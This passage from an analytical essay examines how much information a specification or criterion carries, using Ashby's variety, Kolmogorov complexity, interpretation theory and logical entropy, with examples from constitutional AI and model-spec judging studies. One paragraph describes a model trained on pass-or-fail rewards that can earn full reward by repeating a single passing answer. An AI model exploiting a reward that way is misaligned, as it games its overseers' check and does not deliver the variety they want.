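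No term in the inequality measures the length of a goal's description. Somebody sets the goal earlier, by choosing which readout to score and how to weight its errors. In Ruffini's example of a home thermostat, the schedule of desired temperatures is part of the world, along with the weather and the people in the house, so its bits are included in K(W) and not counted separately. Like Ashby's law, the score cannot distinguish the right goal from a wrong one, because a steady 80 degrees is as easy to compress as a steady 36.5. Recording the error instead of the temperature makes no difference, since a constant error of 43.5 degrees is also easy to compress. Ruffini remarks that Conant and Ashby's entropy can give good scores to trivial, predictable outcomes, and the same objection applies to his own measure, which covers only the output and what the regulator shares with the world. *A "good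 regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) does include a set G of good states in its theorem, but takes the set as given, as Ashby did.

### How many criteria a message can tell apart

Suppose an officer has only two signals, one flag for the height order and two flags for the birthday order. Each signal takes 1 bit, although the height order removes far more variety. The officer and the sergeant could agree to swap the meanings, or to let one flag stand for the whole building code. For any criterion, there is some code in which its text is a single bit. The length of a message therefore places no limit on what the criterion does unless the code is also specified.

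Whatever the code, an overseer who can send 10 bits to a fixed interpreter can choose from at most 1,024 criteria. If the overseer might want any one of 2,000 acceptable sets, some of those sets must share a message. This does no harm if one criterion is adequate for all the sets that share a message.

The dinner guests are a small example of this. Suppose the host knows who is coming and the butler understands only the names of drinks. No drink in the cellar suits all three guests, so the host must choose between two messages, "sherry" and "gin", which takes 1 bit. A butler who knows what each guest drinks needs only one standing instruction, so the host sends 0 bits per dinner.

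## How much the interpreter adds to a short criterion

The more an interpreter already knows, as the butler did, the less the author has to write. At the extreme, the interpreter already knows the whole criterion and needs only a signal to apply it.

### A criterion one bit long

Suppose somebody tosses a coin for each of the squad's 3,628,800 arrangements, heads for pass and tails for fail, and records the verdicts in a book of 3,628,800 bits. The book defines an arbitrary criterion, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the book would print it on an ordinary universal computer U. We can build another computer, V, that prints the book and stops if the first digit it receives is a 1. If the first digit is a 0, V runs U on the remaining digits and prints the output. On V, the coin-tossed criterion has a one-bit description, and every other string's shortest description is at most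 one bit longer than it was on U.

V can run anything that U can, so it is universal and the invariance theorem applies to the pair. But a program that makes U behave like V has to include the book, so the constant in the theorem is about 3.6 million bits, while the text whose length it is meant to bound is one bit long. V is consistent with the theorem, and the same construction works for any other partition.

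Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a sender and a receiver have to agree on a code before they communicate. A fair account of a short text should include whatever they had to settle:

K_U(criterion) ≤ length of text + K_U(V) + c

K_U(V) is the complexity of the interpreter V. The inequality holds because someone who has only U could receive the description of V first and then the text. For the coin-tossed criterion, the right-hand side is 1 bit plus about 3.6 million. Moving bits from the text into the interpreter shortens the text, but the total cannot fall below the complexity of the criterion on U, up to a constant. The total still depends on U, but whoever measures it can fix U before anyone chooses a criterion, so that nobody can hide the criterion in U.

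Codebooks are still worth having because people use them more than once. If the officer wants one flag to mean the height order, somebody must first explain this to the sergeant, which takes at least the 64 bits of the order. After that, each parade needs 1 bit instead of 64. The total for two parades is 66 bits with the flag and 128 without it, and for a hundred it is 164 bits against 6,400.

### Who bears the cost of the codebook

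In the flag example, the officer has to supply the information needed to interpret the signal. The same would be true if the officer wanted the coin-tossed criterion and nobody else had the book. The officer would then have to supply 3.6 million bits, and counting only the final signal would leave them out, even if they were supplied the day before the parade.

But the author of a criterion does not supply most of what its reader knows. The officer did not teach the sergeant English, or what height is. When the reader is a machine, that knowledge comes from whoever built or trained it. The clearest example is a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic was developing constitutional AI, a method in which a model gets feedback from another model that has a list of written principles, rather than from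 people. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested cutting the list to a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants whose responses expressed no interest in things like power, which the principle did not mention.

"Do what is good for humanity" has 23 letters, or 46 bits in the signallers' code, and those bits clearly did not contain a view about power. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal interpretation, takes up Kundu and colleagues' point that the model fills in the meaning of such a phrase from its training data. The model may therefore lean towards the perspectives best represented in that data, in ways that are hard to detect before anyone uses it. The trainer supplies the codebook, and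 the trainer's data determine what it contains. An author who wants a different meaning from the one the model has learned must write out the difference. This fits Kundu and colleagues' other finding, that more detailed principles gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

One might also leave out what the interpreter adds, on the ground that all criteria share it. The sergeant uses the same English for the height order, the birthday order and every other order in the drill book, so it cancels when we compare two of them. People normally measure texts this way, and it is reasonable as long as the interpreter would have been the same if the author had wanted something else. English meets that condition, unlike V. A language model is somewhere in between. Nobody collected its training text for the sake of one sentence about humanity, but its makers may also have trained it towards particular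 behaviour, in which case a sentence that later seems to produce that behaviour is responsible for little of it.

Each of these answers is right for some interpreters, depending on who settled what the criterion means. For an overseer of limited capacity, the relevant quantity is how much is left to write once the interpreter is given. This can be as low as the conditional complexity, K(criterion | interpreter), if the author knows the interpreter, but an author who doesn't may have to write more. The conditional complexity may be tiny even when the interpreter is enormous.

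### What the interpreter holds and what the author knows about it

A sergeant's knowledge might take billions of bits to write down, but the officer will never have to think about most of it. The officer may still be unsure only whether the sergeant reads "left" as the men's left or the officer's. If the two readings are equally likely, the officer's uncertainty about the verdicts, given the text, is 1 bit. The total amount the sergeant knows has no bearing on whether the squad ends up facing the wrong way.

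If the officer knows that the sergeant always reads "left" as the officer's left, the officer can write "right" instead, which is one letter longer. An interpreter with a peculiar but known reading is therefore harmless here. If the reading is unknown, the rank forms in mirror image half the time, and the sergeant reports no problem because the order was obeyed as read. This suggests that not knowing which interpreter will be used is a greater risk to an author than anything the interpreter contains.

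Information theory has a version of the same contrast. Suppose two people share a code designed for the wrong probabilities. They assigned the height order a ten-bit signal because they expected it once in a thousand parades, but the officer gives it at every other parade. A better code would use one bit for the order, but the sergeant never misunderstands the longer signal. According to *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness* (2014), a wrong distribution that both parties share makes compression worse without causing confusion, which arises when their distributions differ.

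Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, describe how bad the confusion can be. When both parties rank all the possible messages in the same order of likelihood, the sender can give just a number, such as 7 for the seventh most likely message, which is about as short as a message can get. But suppose the sergeant's ranking is the same as the officer's except that the officer's hundredth order comes first. Every number from 1 to 100 now picks out the wrong order, but still a valid one that the sergeant can carry out.

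Their remedy resembles ordinary speech. Both parties have a dictionary that lists several possible meanings for each expression, and the receiver picks the one that seems most likely. The sender assumes that the receiver's probability for any meaning is within a factor α of the sender's own, in either direction. The sender therefore uses the shortest expression for which, by the sender's estimate, the intended meaning is more than α² times as probable as any other. The factor is squared because the receiver may think the intended meaning α times less likely and its rival α times more likely. If the officer thinks the men's own left is ten times as likely a reading as the other, the plain order is safe for α = 2, because α² is only 4. If α = 4, α² is 16, so the officer should add "their own".

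With a suitable random dictionary, the average length of a message is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2

where H(p) is the entropy of the sender's distribution. No scheme that is safe for every such receiver can do better than H(p) + log₂ α for all distributions. Avoiding ambiguity altogether is much more expensive. With a thousand possible orders, an unambiguous language needs about 9 bits for at least one of them, even when both parties are certain in advance that this is the order coming.

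These results count against the idea that uncertainty is the main threat, because they show that allowing for it adds little to the length of a message. Haramaty and Sudan (2012), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, write Δ for log₂ α and suggest that it might be as large as 50 in natural communication. The two parties' probabilities could then differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the message would still need only about 100 extra bits. That is 50 letters in the signallers' code, which is few enough for an overseer to accept.

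This small overhead assumes that the sender knows α and that the parties share a dictionary that is independent of their beliefs. Haramaty and Sudan doubt the second assumption, since people's beliefs may well shape their dictionaries. If so, a reader who disagrees with the author about what is likely may also disagree about what the words can mean, and the guarantee no longer holds. Without shared randomness, the best general scheme they found has a length of order H(P) + Δ + log log N for N possible messages. This is still short, but both parties must have agreed on the scheme itself.

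Uncertainty about the rule itself can lengthen a message far more. Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2015), in *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*, consider two parties who each hold some of the facts of a case. The receiver has a rule g for turning all the facts into a verdict. The sender knows only a rule f that gives the same verdict as g in all but a small share of cases. When the two parties' facts are statistically independent, this uncertainty multiplies the length of the message by no more than a constant, provided the parties accept a few more errors. When the facts are correlated, a task that would take 1 bit with a common rule can take on the order of √n bits, where n is the length of the sender's facts in bits. For a million bits of facts, that is on the order of a thousand bits. Settling on a common rule first doesn't help, because in general that can take more bits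 than sending all the facts.

Ghazi and colleagues treat the receiver's rule as correct, whereas an overseer would want the author's. This makes little difference to the amount of communication needed, because the two rules are nearly identical and a method that usually gives the right answer under one will usually do so under the other.

The claim needs two qualifications. First, an interpreter that holds too little is a problem even for an author who knows it perfectly. If the only reader available is a machine that can interpret only a numbered list of arrangements, someone with an irregular criterion must send millions of bits and may not have the capacity. Second, an author could know every line of an interpreter's program and still be unable to foresee what it will pass, as mathematicians were for centuries with Fermat's rule. The uncertainty that matters is therefore about the interpreter's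 verdicts, not about which interpreter is at work. With that correction, I think the claim holds for capable readers.

### Going on in the same way

The officer could try to remove the uncertainty by testing the sergeant. Suppose the officer has watched the sergeant line up squads of every size up to ten by height, always correctly. The next squad has eleven men. The rule "tallest on the left for up to ten men, tallest on the right for more" fits every parade so far just as well as the rule the officer had in mind.

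Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a case like this in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke generalized the case in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines "quus" as the operation that gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has worked out is consistent with having meant quus by "plus", in which case 68 plus 57 is 5. Explaining that adding means counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the person has counted only finitely many heaps, and "count" has deviant readings too. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the person settles which operation "plus" meant.

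Quus has a longer definition than addition on an ordinary computer, but on a computer like V, which has quus built in, quus could take one bit and addition more. Any argument from the length of their definitions therefore assumes a particular interpreter.

Wittgenstein replies that explaining rules by further rules must eventually end in a practice. People with similar training do in fact apply a rule in the same way, without consulting another rule about how to read it. Kripke develops this into the view that we count someone as meaning addition if their answers agree with the community's. This reply does not supply the fact the sceptic asked for, but it does give an author something to check, namely whether a text's likely readers agree about cases. An overseer needs more than their agreement. If every sergeant takes "left" the other way, on the community view the officer has misused the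 word, but the soldiers still do not form the rank the officer wanted.

Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that lists of principles for AI systems have a gap that adding principles cannot close. The gap has more ordinary causes than the quus problem: principles conflict or are too broad to settle a case, or the facts are unclear. Razeghi relies on figures from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which used two datasets of paired AI responses in which people had marked the better one. A language model judged which response each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. When all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, people had still chosen the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the second. Razeghi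 describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. But the people had never seen these principles, which Buyl and colleagues borrowed from another project, so their choices cannot show how readers apply a text. The conflicts do show how often a list leaves the choice open, at least by one model's judgements.

### Readers of the same principles

Better evidence comes from experiments that give several readers the same text, though the readers are mostly language models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write more than 410,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values. Three models from different companies then read the whole of OpenAI's model spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and judged 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models to such requests.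 Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of the responses, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%.

Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. The average is 72.2%. Judges who found problems at random, at the average rate of these three, would have agreed 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

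(0.722 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42

Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the spec rather than to oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories violated factual accuracy. If an author had tested the spec on o3 and then switched to Claude as the judge, nearly a third of the verdicts would have changed. Treating Claude as the stricter reader would not have fixed this, because each judge was stricter than the others in some cases. The requests were deliberately hard, however, so these rates probably overstate the disagreement over everyday requests.

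Conflicts between principles could explain some of that disagreement, but models also disagree when they apply one rule at a time. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They asked five smaller, openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%. Unanimity among five is a demanding standard, since five independent judges who each departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time would miss it in half of all cases. To miss it in 85%, each would have to depart from the usual verdict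 about a third of the time.

Some disagreement between readers may come from inconsistency within each reader. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models apply short written principles to pairs of responses and say which response each principle favoured. When two different models both treated a principle as applicable, they favoured the same response 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a model compared with itself. Changing the reader therefore raised disagreement only from 19.5% to 27%, and most of the uncertainty for the principle's author would have remained even if the author had known which model would apply it. They also kept the principles fixed and changed only the way of combining them. A model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles on 73.4% of pairs. They conclude that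 one should evaluate a constitution together with whatever executes it.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of disagreement. Let x be the probability that a given reader would say a rule permits a given case, and x̄ the average of x over all readers. The disagreement on that case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

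The first term on the right measures indecision within readers, and the second measures differences between them. For example, a student might use AI to quiz herself on the course under the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework." If one reader is certain that the rule permits this and another is certain that it doesn't, d is 1, all of it from difference. If both are equally likely to say yes or no, d is also 1, but all of it is from indecision. If they say yes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, d is 0.96, of which 0.60 is indecision and 0.36 is difference. Choosing the reader in advance removes only the difference between readers.

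Writing a longer criterion only partly solves the problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports 191 remaining disagreements when three newer models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled conversations under a detailed constitution. In most of the sample that the researchers checked by hand, each model cited a different provision of the constitution, and a person could decide between them only by bringing in a view about how suspicious to be of the user. The researchers then added an instruction about how cautious to be, but the models interpreted that differently too, much as Kripke's sceptic would expect.

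Extra text can also change how an interpreter reads the existing text. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), models judged the same scenarios against a rule both on its own and within a full set. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. An author who tests rules separately but issues them together may therefore get more lenient verdicts than in testing.

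Careful rewording can reduce disagreement more than adding rules does. He and colleagues took five rules that produced a lot of disagreement and had a model rewrite them until another model gave nearly the same verdicts under twelve styles of legal interpretation. "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" became "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". This added 23 letters, or 46 bits in the signallers' code, and the average entropy of the verdicts fell from 0.413 to 0.033. He and colleagues warn that such agreement does not guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. Another of their rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe fails the old version on a strict reading but passes the new one. Very few everyday responses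 promote torture, so readers may agree about the new rule mainly because almost everything passes it.

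## The distinctions a criterion draws

A rule that almost everything passes separates very few outcomes from the rest, which suggests measuring a criterion by the distinctions it draws. These would be counted only after an interpreter had judged every outcome, so padding, rewording and codebooks could not change the count. That is an advantage if the aim is to match Ashby's η.

If we ignore a criterion's text, only its partition is left to measure, and we can count the partition's distinctions in at least three ways.

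### Cells, pairs and bits

The number of cells is the easiest to find. A pass-or-fail rule has two cells, or one if everything passes or everything fails, because a partition has no empty cells.

Ellerman (2009), in *Counting Distinctions*, counts pairs instead. A distinction, in this sense, is a pair of outcomes that lie in different cells, so a rule that passes a outcomes and fails b draws a × b distinctions. To compare sets of different sizes, Ellerman counts each pair in both orders and divides by N², the number of ways to draw two outcomes when the same one may come up twice. The result is the logical entropy of the partition:

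h = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of outcomes that fall in a cell, and the sum runs over all cells. The value of h is the probability that two outcomes drawn at random lie in different cells. The formula is older than its name. The statistician Gini used it in 1912 to measure diversity, and Alan Turing used Σ p², the chance of a repeat, in wartime codebreaking.

The remaining measure is the Shannon entropy of the cells: H = Σ p log₂(1/p). If all outcomes are equally likely, H is the average number of bits that a verdict conveys.

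In the squad of ten, 2,903,040 arrangements pass the birthday order and 725,760 fail it, so the order separates about 2.1 × 10¹² pairs. Its logical entropy is 1 − 0.8² − 0.2², or 0.32, and its Shannon entropy is 0.72 bits. (The order also removes 0.32 bits of variety, but the match with the logical entropy is a coincidence.) Only one arrangement passes the height order, so that order separates only the 3,628,799 pairs that include it. The table adds the order "Smith stands left of Jones", which exactly half of the arrangements pass, and the book of coin-tossed verdicts, which about half pass.

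| Criterion | Cells | Pairs separated | Logical entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height order | 2 | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ bits |
| Birthday order | 2 | 2.1 × 10¹² | 0.32 | 0.72 bits |
| "Smith stands left of Jones" | 2 | 3.3 × 10¹² | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Coin-tossed book | 2 | about 3.3 × 10¹² | about 0.5 | about 1 bit |

The height order is far more selective than the birthday order, yet it separates only about 1/580,000 as many pairs of arrangements and has less than a hundred-thousandth of the entropy. This is because nearly all pairs consist of two wrong arrangements, and the height order does not distinguish between wrong arrangements.

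Shannon's measure and the pair count are more closely related than they appear in the table. Ellerman reads Shannon's measure as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to make all the distinctions, and logical entropy as a count of the distinctions. The farmer's eight breeds of chick form 28 pairs. A question that splits the breeds into two groups of four separates 16 pairs. A second question, which splits each four into twos, separates 8 more, and a third separates the last 4. Each question is worth 1 bit, although the second and third each separate only half as many new pairs as the one before.

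All three counts belong to a family that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. The Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

and it can be read as an effective number of cells. As *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out, order 0 is the plain count, order 1 (taken as a limit) is Shannon entropy turned back from a logarithm into a number, and order 2 is 1/Σ p², which equals 1/(1 − h). For the birthday order these come to 2, 1.65 and 1.47. For the height order they come to 2, 1.000004 and 1.0000006.

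The lower the order, the more a rare type counts. Only order 0, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) calls a measure of variety, gives full weight to a cell that holds one arrangement in 3.6 million. An overseer who wants only that arrangement might reasonably prefer order 0, even though it does not distinguish the two orders.

### One bit per verdict

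Suppose a share p of outcomes pass. The entropy of the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of H is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only when p is one half. H is 1 bit there and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a pass-or-fail criterion yields at most 1 bit for each outcome judged.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies this to training AI models on tasks where each attempt either passes or fails. If four of eight attempts pass, each verdict carries 1 bit. If two or six pass, each carries 0.81 bits, and if one or seven pass, each carries 0.54 bits.

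The pass rate depends on the squad as well as on the order. The figure of 6.4 millionths of a bit for the height order assumes that the men fall in at random. The officer gets a full bit from the sergeant's verdict if a half-trained squad gets the order right half the time, and no information if the squad is perfectly drilled. The order and its two cells are the same in all three cases.

An overseer who wants more than 1 bit can ask for the clauses of a criterion to be reported separately. In one of Ashby's exercises, a bacteriologist tests whether a species destroys each of ten substances. Each test yields 1 bit, and the ten together can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, species. In general, m independent clauses reported separately can yield 2ᵐ cells. Fewer clauses are needed if each has more than two grades. In another exercise, each personality test sorts people into five grades and so yields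 up to 2.3 bits, and 14 tests could distinguish all of the two billion people then alive.

When the clauses are combined into one pass-or-fail verdict, however, adding clauses can make the rule stricter but each verdict less informative. Suppose half of all species destroy any given substance, independently of whether they destroy the others, and the bacteriologist reports only whether a species destroys all ten. One species in 1,024 passes, so the report carries 0.011 bits on average, compared with 10 bits for the separate results.

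The figure of 2ᵐ is a maximum, and the height and birthday orders do not reach it. Only one arrangement passes the height order, and it either passes or fails the birthday order, so only three of the four possible combinations of verdicts occur. If the two men who share a birthday are also next to each other in height, no arrangement passes both orders.

The farmer and his wife together reach the maximum of 16 classes because every breed has both sexes. Their bits add up exactly, but the fractions of pairs they separate do not. If the chicks are spread evenly over the classes, the farmer separates 7/8 of random pairs and his wife 1/2, but together they separate only 15/16, because 7/16 of the pairs are separated by both of them.

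*Counting Distinctions* proves that any two partitions with more than one cell each must have some overlap of this kind. Suppose two chicks differ in breed. If they also differ in sex, both people can tell them apart. If they don't, any third chick of the opposite sex must differ in breed from at least one of them, and both people can tell that pair apart. Bits are a better unit than pairs for adding up what independent clauses contribute, because adding pairs counts the overlap twice.

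A pass also doesn't identify which of the passing outcomes occurred. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this point to an AI model whose training rewards it with 1 for each output that passes a check and 0 for each that fails. A model that always repeats a single passing answer earns the same average reward as one that gives every passing answer in turn, so the reward alone does not favor either. A criterion that judges answers one at a time cannot require variety, because variety is a property of the set of answers. Grading each answer more finely would not change this, since a model that always repeated one top-graded answer would still earn the maximum.

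### Ashby's vetoer

One bit can still be enough to govern a large system. Ashby describes a regulator R whose only input takes two values, good and bad. R keeps changing state while the input is bad and stays as it is while the input is good. Ashby then couples R to a system T so that each affects the other and R's input is good exactly when T is in η.

R and T together can rest only if each is at rest in the conditions the other provides, since a change in either part changes the whole. R can rest only while its input is good, and its input is good only while T is in η, the set of acceptable states. So the whole can rest only in an acceptable state.

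Ashby had built a machine on this plan, the homeostat. Its four needles act on one another in a way set by four switches with 25 positions each, which makes 390,625 settings, or 18.6 bits. The resistances at those positions came from a published table of random numbers. A relay keeps the switches moving until the needles settle at the centre. The relay receives a two-valued signal, and Ashby compares it to a tap that lets variety flow in from the table until the needles settle and then shuts it off. The variety needed to find a good setting comes from the table, so the signal need not contain it.

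This result is attractive for an overseer with little capacity, but it guarantees only where the system can come to rest. That doesn't help if T has no state of rest in η. The system may also cycle forever among states that include bad ones. Ashby's remedy for such cycles is to give R many states and many ways to move between them, which makes them as unlikely as the designer wants.

The coupling must meet a larger requirement, which is to send every acceptable state to "good" and every other state to "bad". Ashby specifies this in one sentence, as a step in building the machine. But a rule that correctly labels every state of T as "good" or "bad" is a perfect criterion. The vetoer shows how little has to pass along the wire once somebody has such a criterion, but not how they got it.

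In Ashby's own examples the criterion was easy to build because a physical quantity already divided the states in the right place. The position of the homeostat's needles can work a relay directly. In a telephone exchange, a selector tries one line after another and stops at the first free one, using the "engaged" or "disengaged" signal from the line itself. The railway signalman's η, which includes "no collision" and any other requirements, has no such signal, so somebody has to construct one.

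The signal may be badly constructed. Suppose a vetoer controls a water bath through a thermometer that reads ten degrees too low. The bath will settle between 46 and 47 degrees instead of between 36 and 37. The signal has two values whether or not the thermometer is accurate, and the channel carries it perfectly.

### When a coarse partition is enough

One partition refines another if each of its cells lies wholly inside a cell of the other. The 16 classes of chick refine both the farmer's partition into eight breeds and his wife's partition into two sexes, but neither of those two refines the other. In Ellerman's terms, a refinement separates every pair that the coarser partition separates, and perhaps more. Refining a partition therefore never lowers the number of cells, the number of pairs separated or the entropy.

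A criterion can separate more pairs than another without refining it. The birthday order separates hundreds of thousands of times as many pairs as the height order but does not refine it, because the one correct rank by height shares a cell of the birthday order with many other ranks. Someone who knew only the verdicts under the birthday order could never tell whether the men had fallen in by height.

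A criterion is adequate here if at least one reachable outcome passes it and every reachable outcome that passes is acceptable. A partition is fine enough to support an adequate criterion if at least one cell contains reachable outcomes and all of them are acceptable. The overseer can then pass such cells and fail the rest, even if the rest mix acceptable and unacceptable outcomes.

Ashby's distant observer of the semaphore can serve as a test. Suppose each arm's positions are numbered from 1 to 8, and a signal is acceptable when arm A's number is no higher than arm B's. The observer cannot tell the arms apart, so he has 36 cells. Eight of them hold a single acceptable combination, with both arms in the same position. The other 28 hold two combinations each, one acceptable and one not.

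Rough set theory, which Pawlak introduced in 1982, describes situations like this. *Double Successive Rough Set Approximations* (2016) calls a set exact if it is a union of cells. The set of acceptable signals is not exact, so the observer has to bracket it between two exact sets. *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) explains these as the elements guaranteed to belong and the elements that possibly belong. Here 8 combinations are guaranteed to be acceptable and all 64 are possibly acceptable, while the true number is 36.

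An overseer who must rely on this observer can still write an adequate criterion: "Both arms must be in the same position." It rejects 28 of the 36 acceptable signals, which may be a serious loss, but it never passes a bad one. If a mechanical stop prevents arm A's number from exceeding arm B's, the bad combination in each mixed cell cannot occur. The observer could then safely pass every cell, losing no acceptable signals, without seeing any better than before.

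How fine the partition must be also depends on what anyone can do with it. In the butler example, without the doctor's advice, the butler has whisky, gin and sherry. One of the three guests is coming, each equally likely, and the host tells the butler something about which one.

| What the butler learns | Cells | Pairs of guests separated | Entropy | Chance of serving an acceptable drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
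| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 bits | 2/3 |
| Whether it is Mrs. B | 2 | 2 | 0.92 bits | 1 |
| Whether it is Mr. A | 2 | 2 | 0.92 bits | 2/3 |
| Exactly who it is | 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1 |

A butler who knows nothing about the guest serves sherry, which suits both men. Learning whether the guest is Mrs. B lets him serve the right drink every time, and the further 0.67 bits that would separate Mr. A from Mr. C would not improve his choice. Learning only whether the guest is Mr. A doesn't help either, because if it isn't, the butler must still choose between gin for Mrs. B and sherry for Mr. C, and will be right half the time.

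*Revelation Control* (2026) gives the general rule. The value of a partition is the average result of choosing the best action in each cell. Refining the partition cannot lower this value, and raises it only when no policy based on the coarser partition would still be optimal given the finer one. The policy "gin for Mrs. B, sherry otherwise" remains optimal when the butler learns exactly who is coming, so the refinement adds no value. If the cellar also stocked red wine and the host wanted Mr. C to have it, the same refinement would add value.

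### Whether variety should track the partition

The case for measuring a specification by its partition is that the partition captures everything the criterion does to the outcomes except label the cells. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) builds its theory on the idea that information is about distinctions, and Ashby defined variety by what an observer can distinguish.

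The butler's table counts against measuring a specification this way. Learning about Mrs. B and learning about Mr. A are equal in cells, pairs and entropy, but the first is worth as much as full knowledge and the second is worth nothing. Any formula that depends only on cell sizes must give the two the same score.

The economists Radner and Stiglitz raised an objection that applies even to a formula that uses more than the sizes. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) reports that they rejected every single-number measure of information because such a measure ranks all partitions, and for some decision the higher-ranked partition will be worth less. Refinement avoids this by leaving many pairs of partitions unranked. An officer who wants the men in order of height has no use for the birthday order's 0.72 bits, but another officer might want only that information.

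The measures of distinctions also omit the labels on the cells. "The men must not stand in order from tallest to shortest" has the same two cells as the height order, with pass and fail exchanged. All the measures therefore give the two orders the same figures, although one permits a single arrangement and the other forbids only that one. *Counting Distinctions* describes a similar case, in which one coin in a set is counterfeit and lighter than the rest. Numbering the coins distinguishes each coin from every other, but somebody still has to weigh them to find the light one.

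The measures also do not reflect how hard it is to describe the boundary. "Smith stands left of Jones" has 22 letters, while the coin-tossed criterion takes 3.6 million bits to write down, yet their figures in the first table are almost the same. The partition therefore cannot replace length as a measure of how much the author has to write.

The number of distinctions is better suited to measuring the information an overseer receives from the people or machines that apply the criterion. A low number does not mean that a specification is inadequate, because two cells are enough for any acceptable set, however large or irregular, if the boundary between them is in the right place. A pass-or-fail rule may give an overseer too little information about what went wrong, but adding a third verdict will not correct a rule that passes the wrong outcomes.

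## The counting argument against short specifications

Somebody still has to state where the boundary between pass and fail lies. There are vastly more possible boundaries than short texts, so most boundaries have no short description. That follows from simple arithmetic, but using it against a real specification also requires assuming that the criterion somebody wants is like most criteria, which is much easier to question.

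### More criteria than texts

Each of N outcomes can pass or fail, so there are 2ᴺ pass-or-fail criteria, or 512 for the butler's nine outcomes. With three verdicts there are 3ᴺ. If we ignore the labels and count every partition, with any number of cells, we get the Bell number of N. For three outcomes it is 5, because all three can share a cell, all three can be in separate cells, or any one can be alone while the other two share. For nine outcomes it is 21,147.

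As for texts, there is one of zero bits (the blank page), two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. Those of k bits or fewer number

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2^(k+1) − 1

There are 2^(k+1) − 1 texts of k bits or fewer, including the empty text. An interpreter turns each text into at most one criterion, so these texts can express at most that many criteria. This is nearly twice the earlier limit of 2ᵏ for a prefix code, because here the reader can see where the text ends. If the butler's host may use up to eight bits, there are 511 texts, so at least one of the 512 criteria cannot be expressed.

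The shortage is far worse for the ten soldiers. Their 3,628,800 arrangements allow 2^3,628,800 pass-or-fail criteria and about 2^61,000,000 partitions of all kinds. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, fills half a page. Fewer than 2^8001 texts are that long or shorter, including meaningless ones. They can express less than 1 in 2^3,620,799 of the criteria, aD share that as a decimal has more than a million zeros after the point. To give a text to even half of the criteria, the author must allow texts of up to 3,628,799 bits, only one bit shorter than the full list of verdicts, which would fill about 227 pages.

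The limit on how many criteria can have short texts is the same however much the interpreter knows. A sergeant who has read every drill manual in the library can match short texts to different criteria than a recruit would, but not to more criteria. The limit also applies to conversation, because k yes-or-no answers from the author can lead to at most 2ᵏ results. The interpreter must be fixed before anyone chooses the criterion, because a codebook written afterwards can assign a one-bit text to any criterion.

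The classic argument of this form concerns electrical switches. In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon asked how to find the best circuit with a required behaviour. A circuit with n two-valued inputs and one two-valued output passes or fails each of 2ⁿ outcomes. Shannon compared the number of possible behaviours with the number of circuits of a given size. In *Boolean Function Complexity* (2012), Jukna traces this method to a 1942 paper by Riordan and Shannon.

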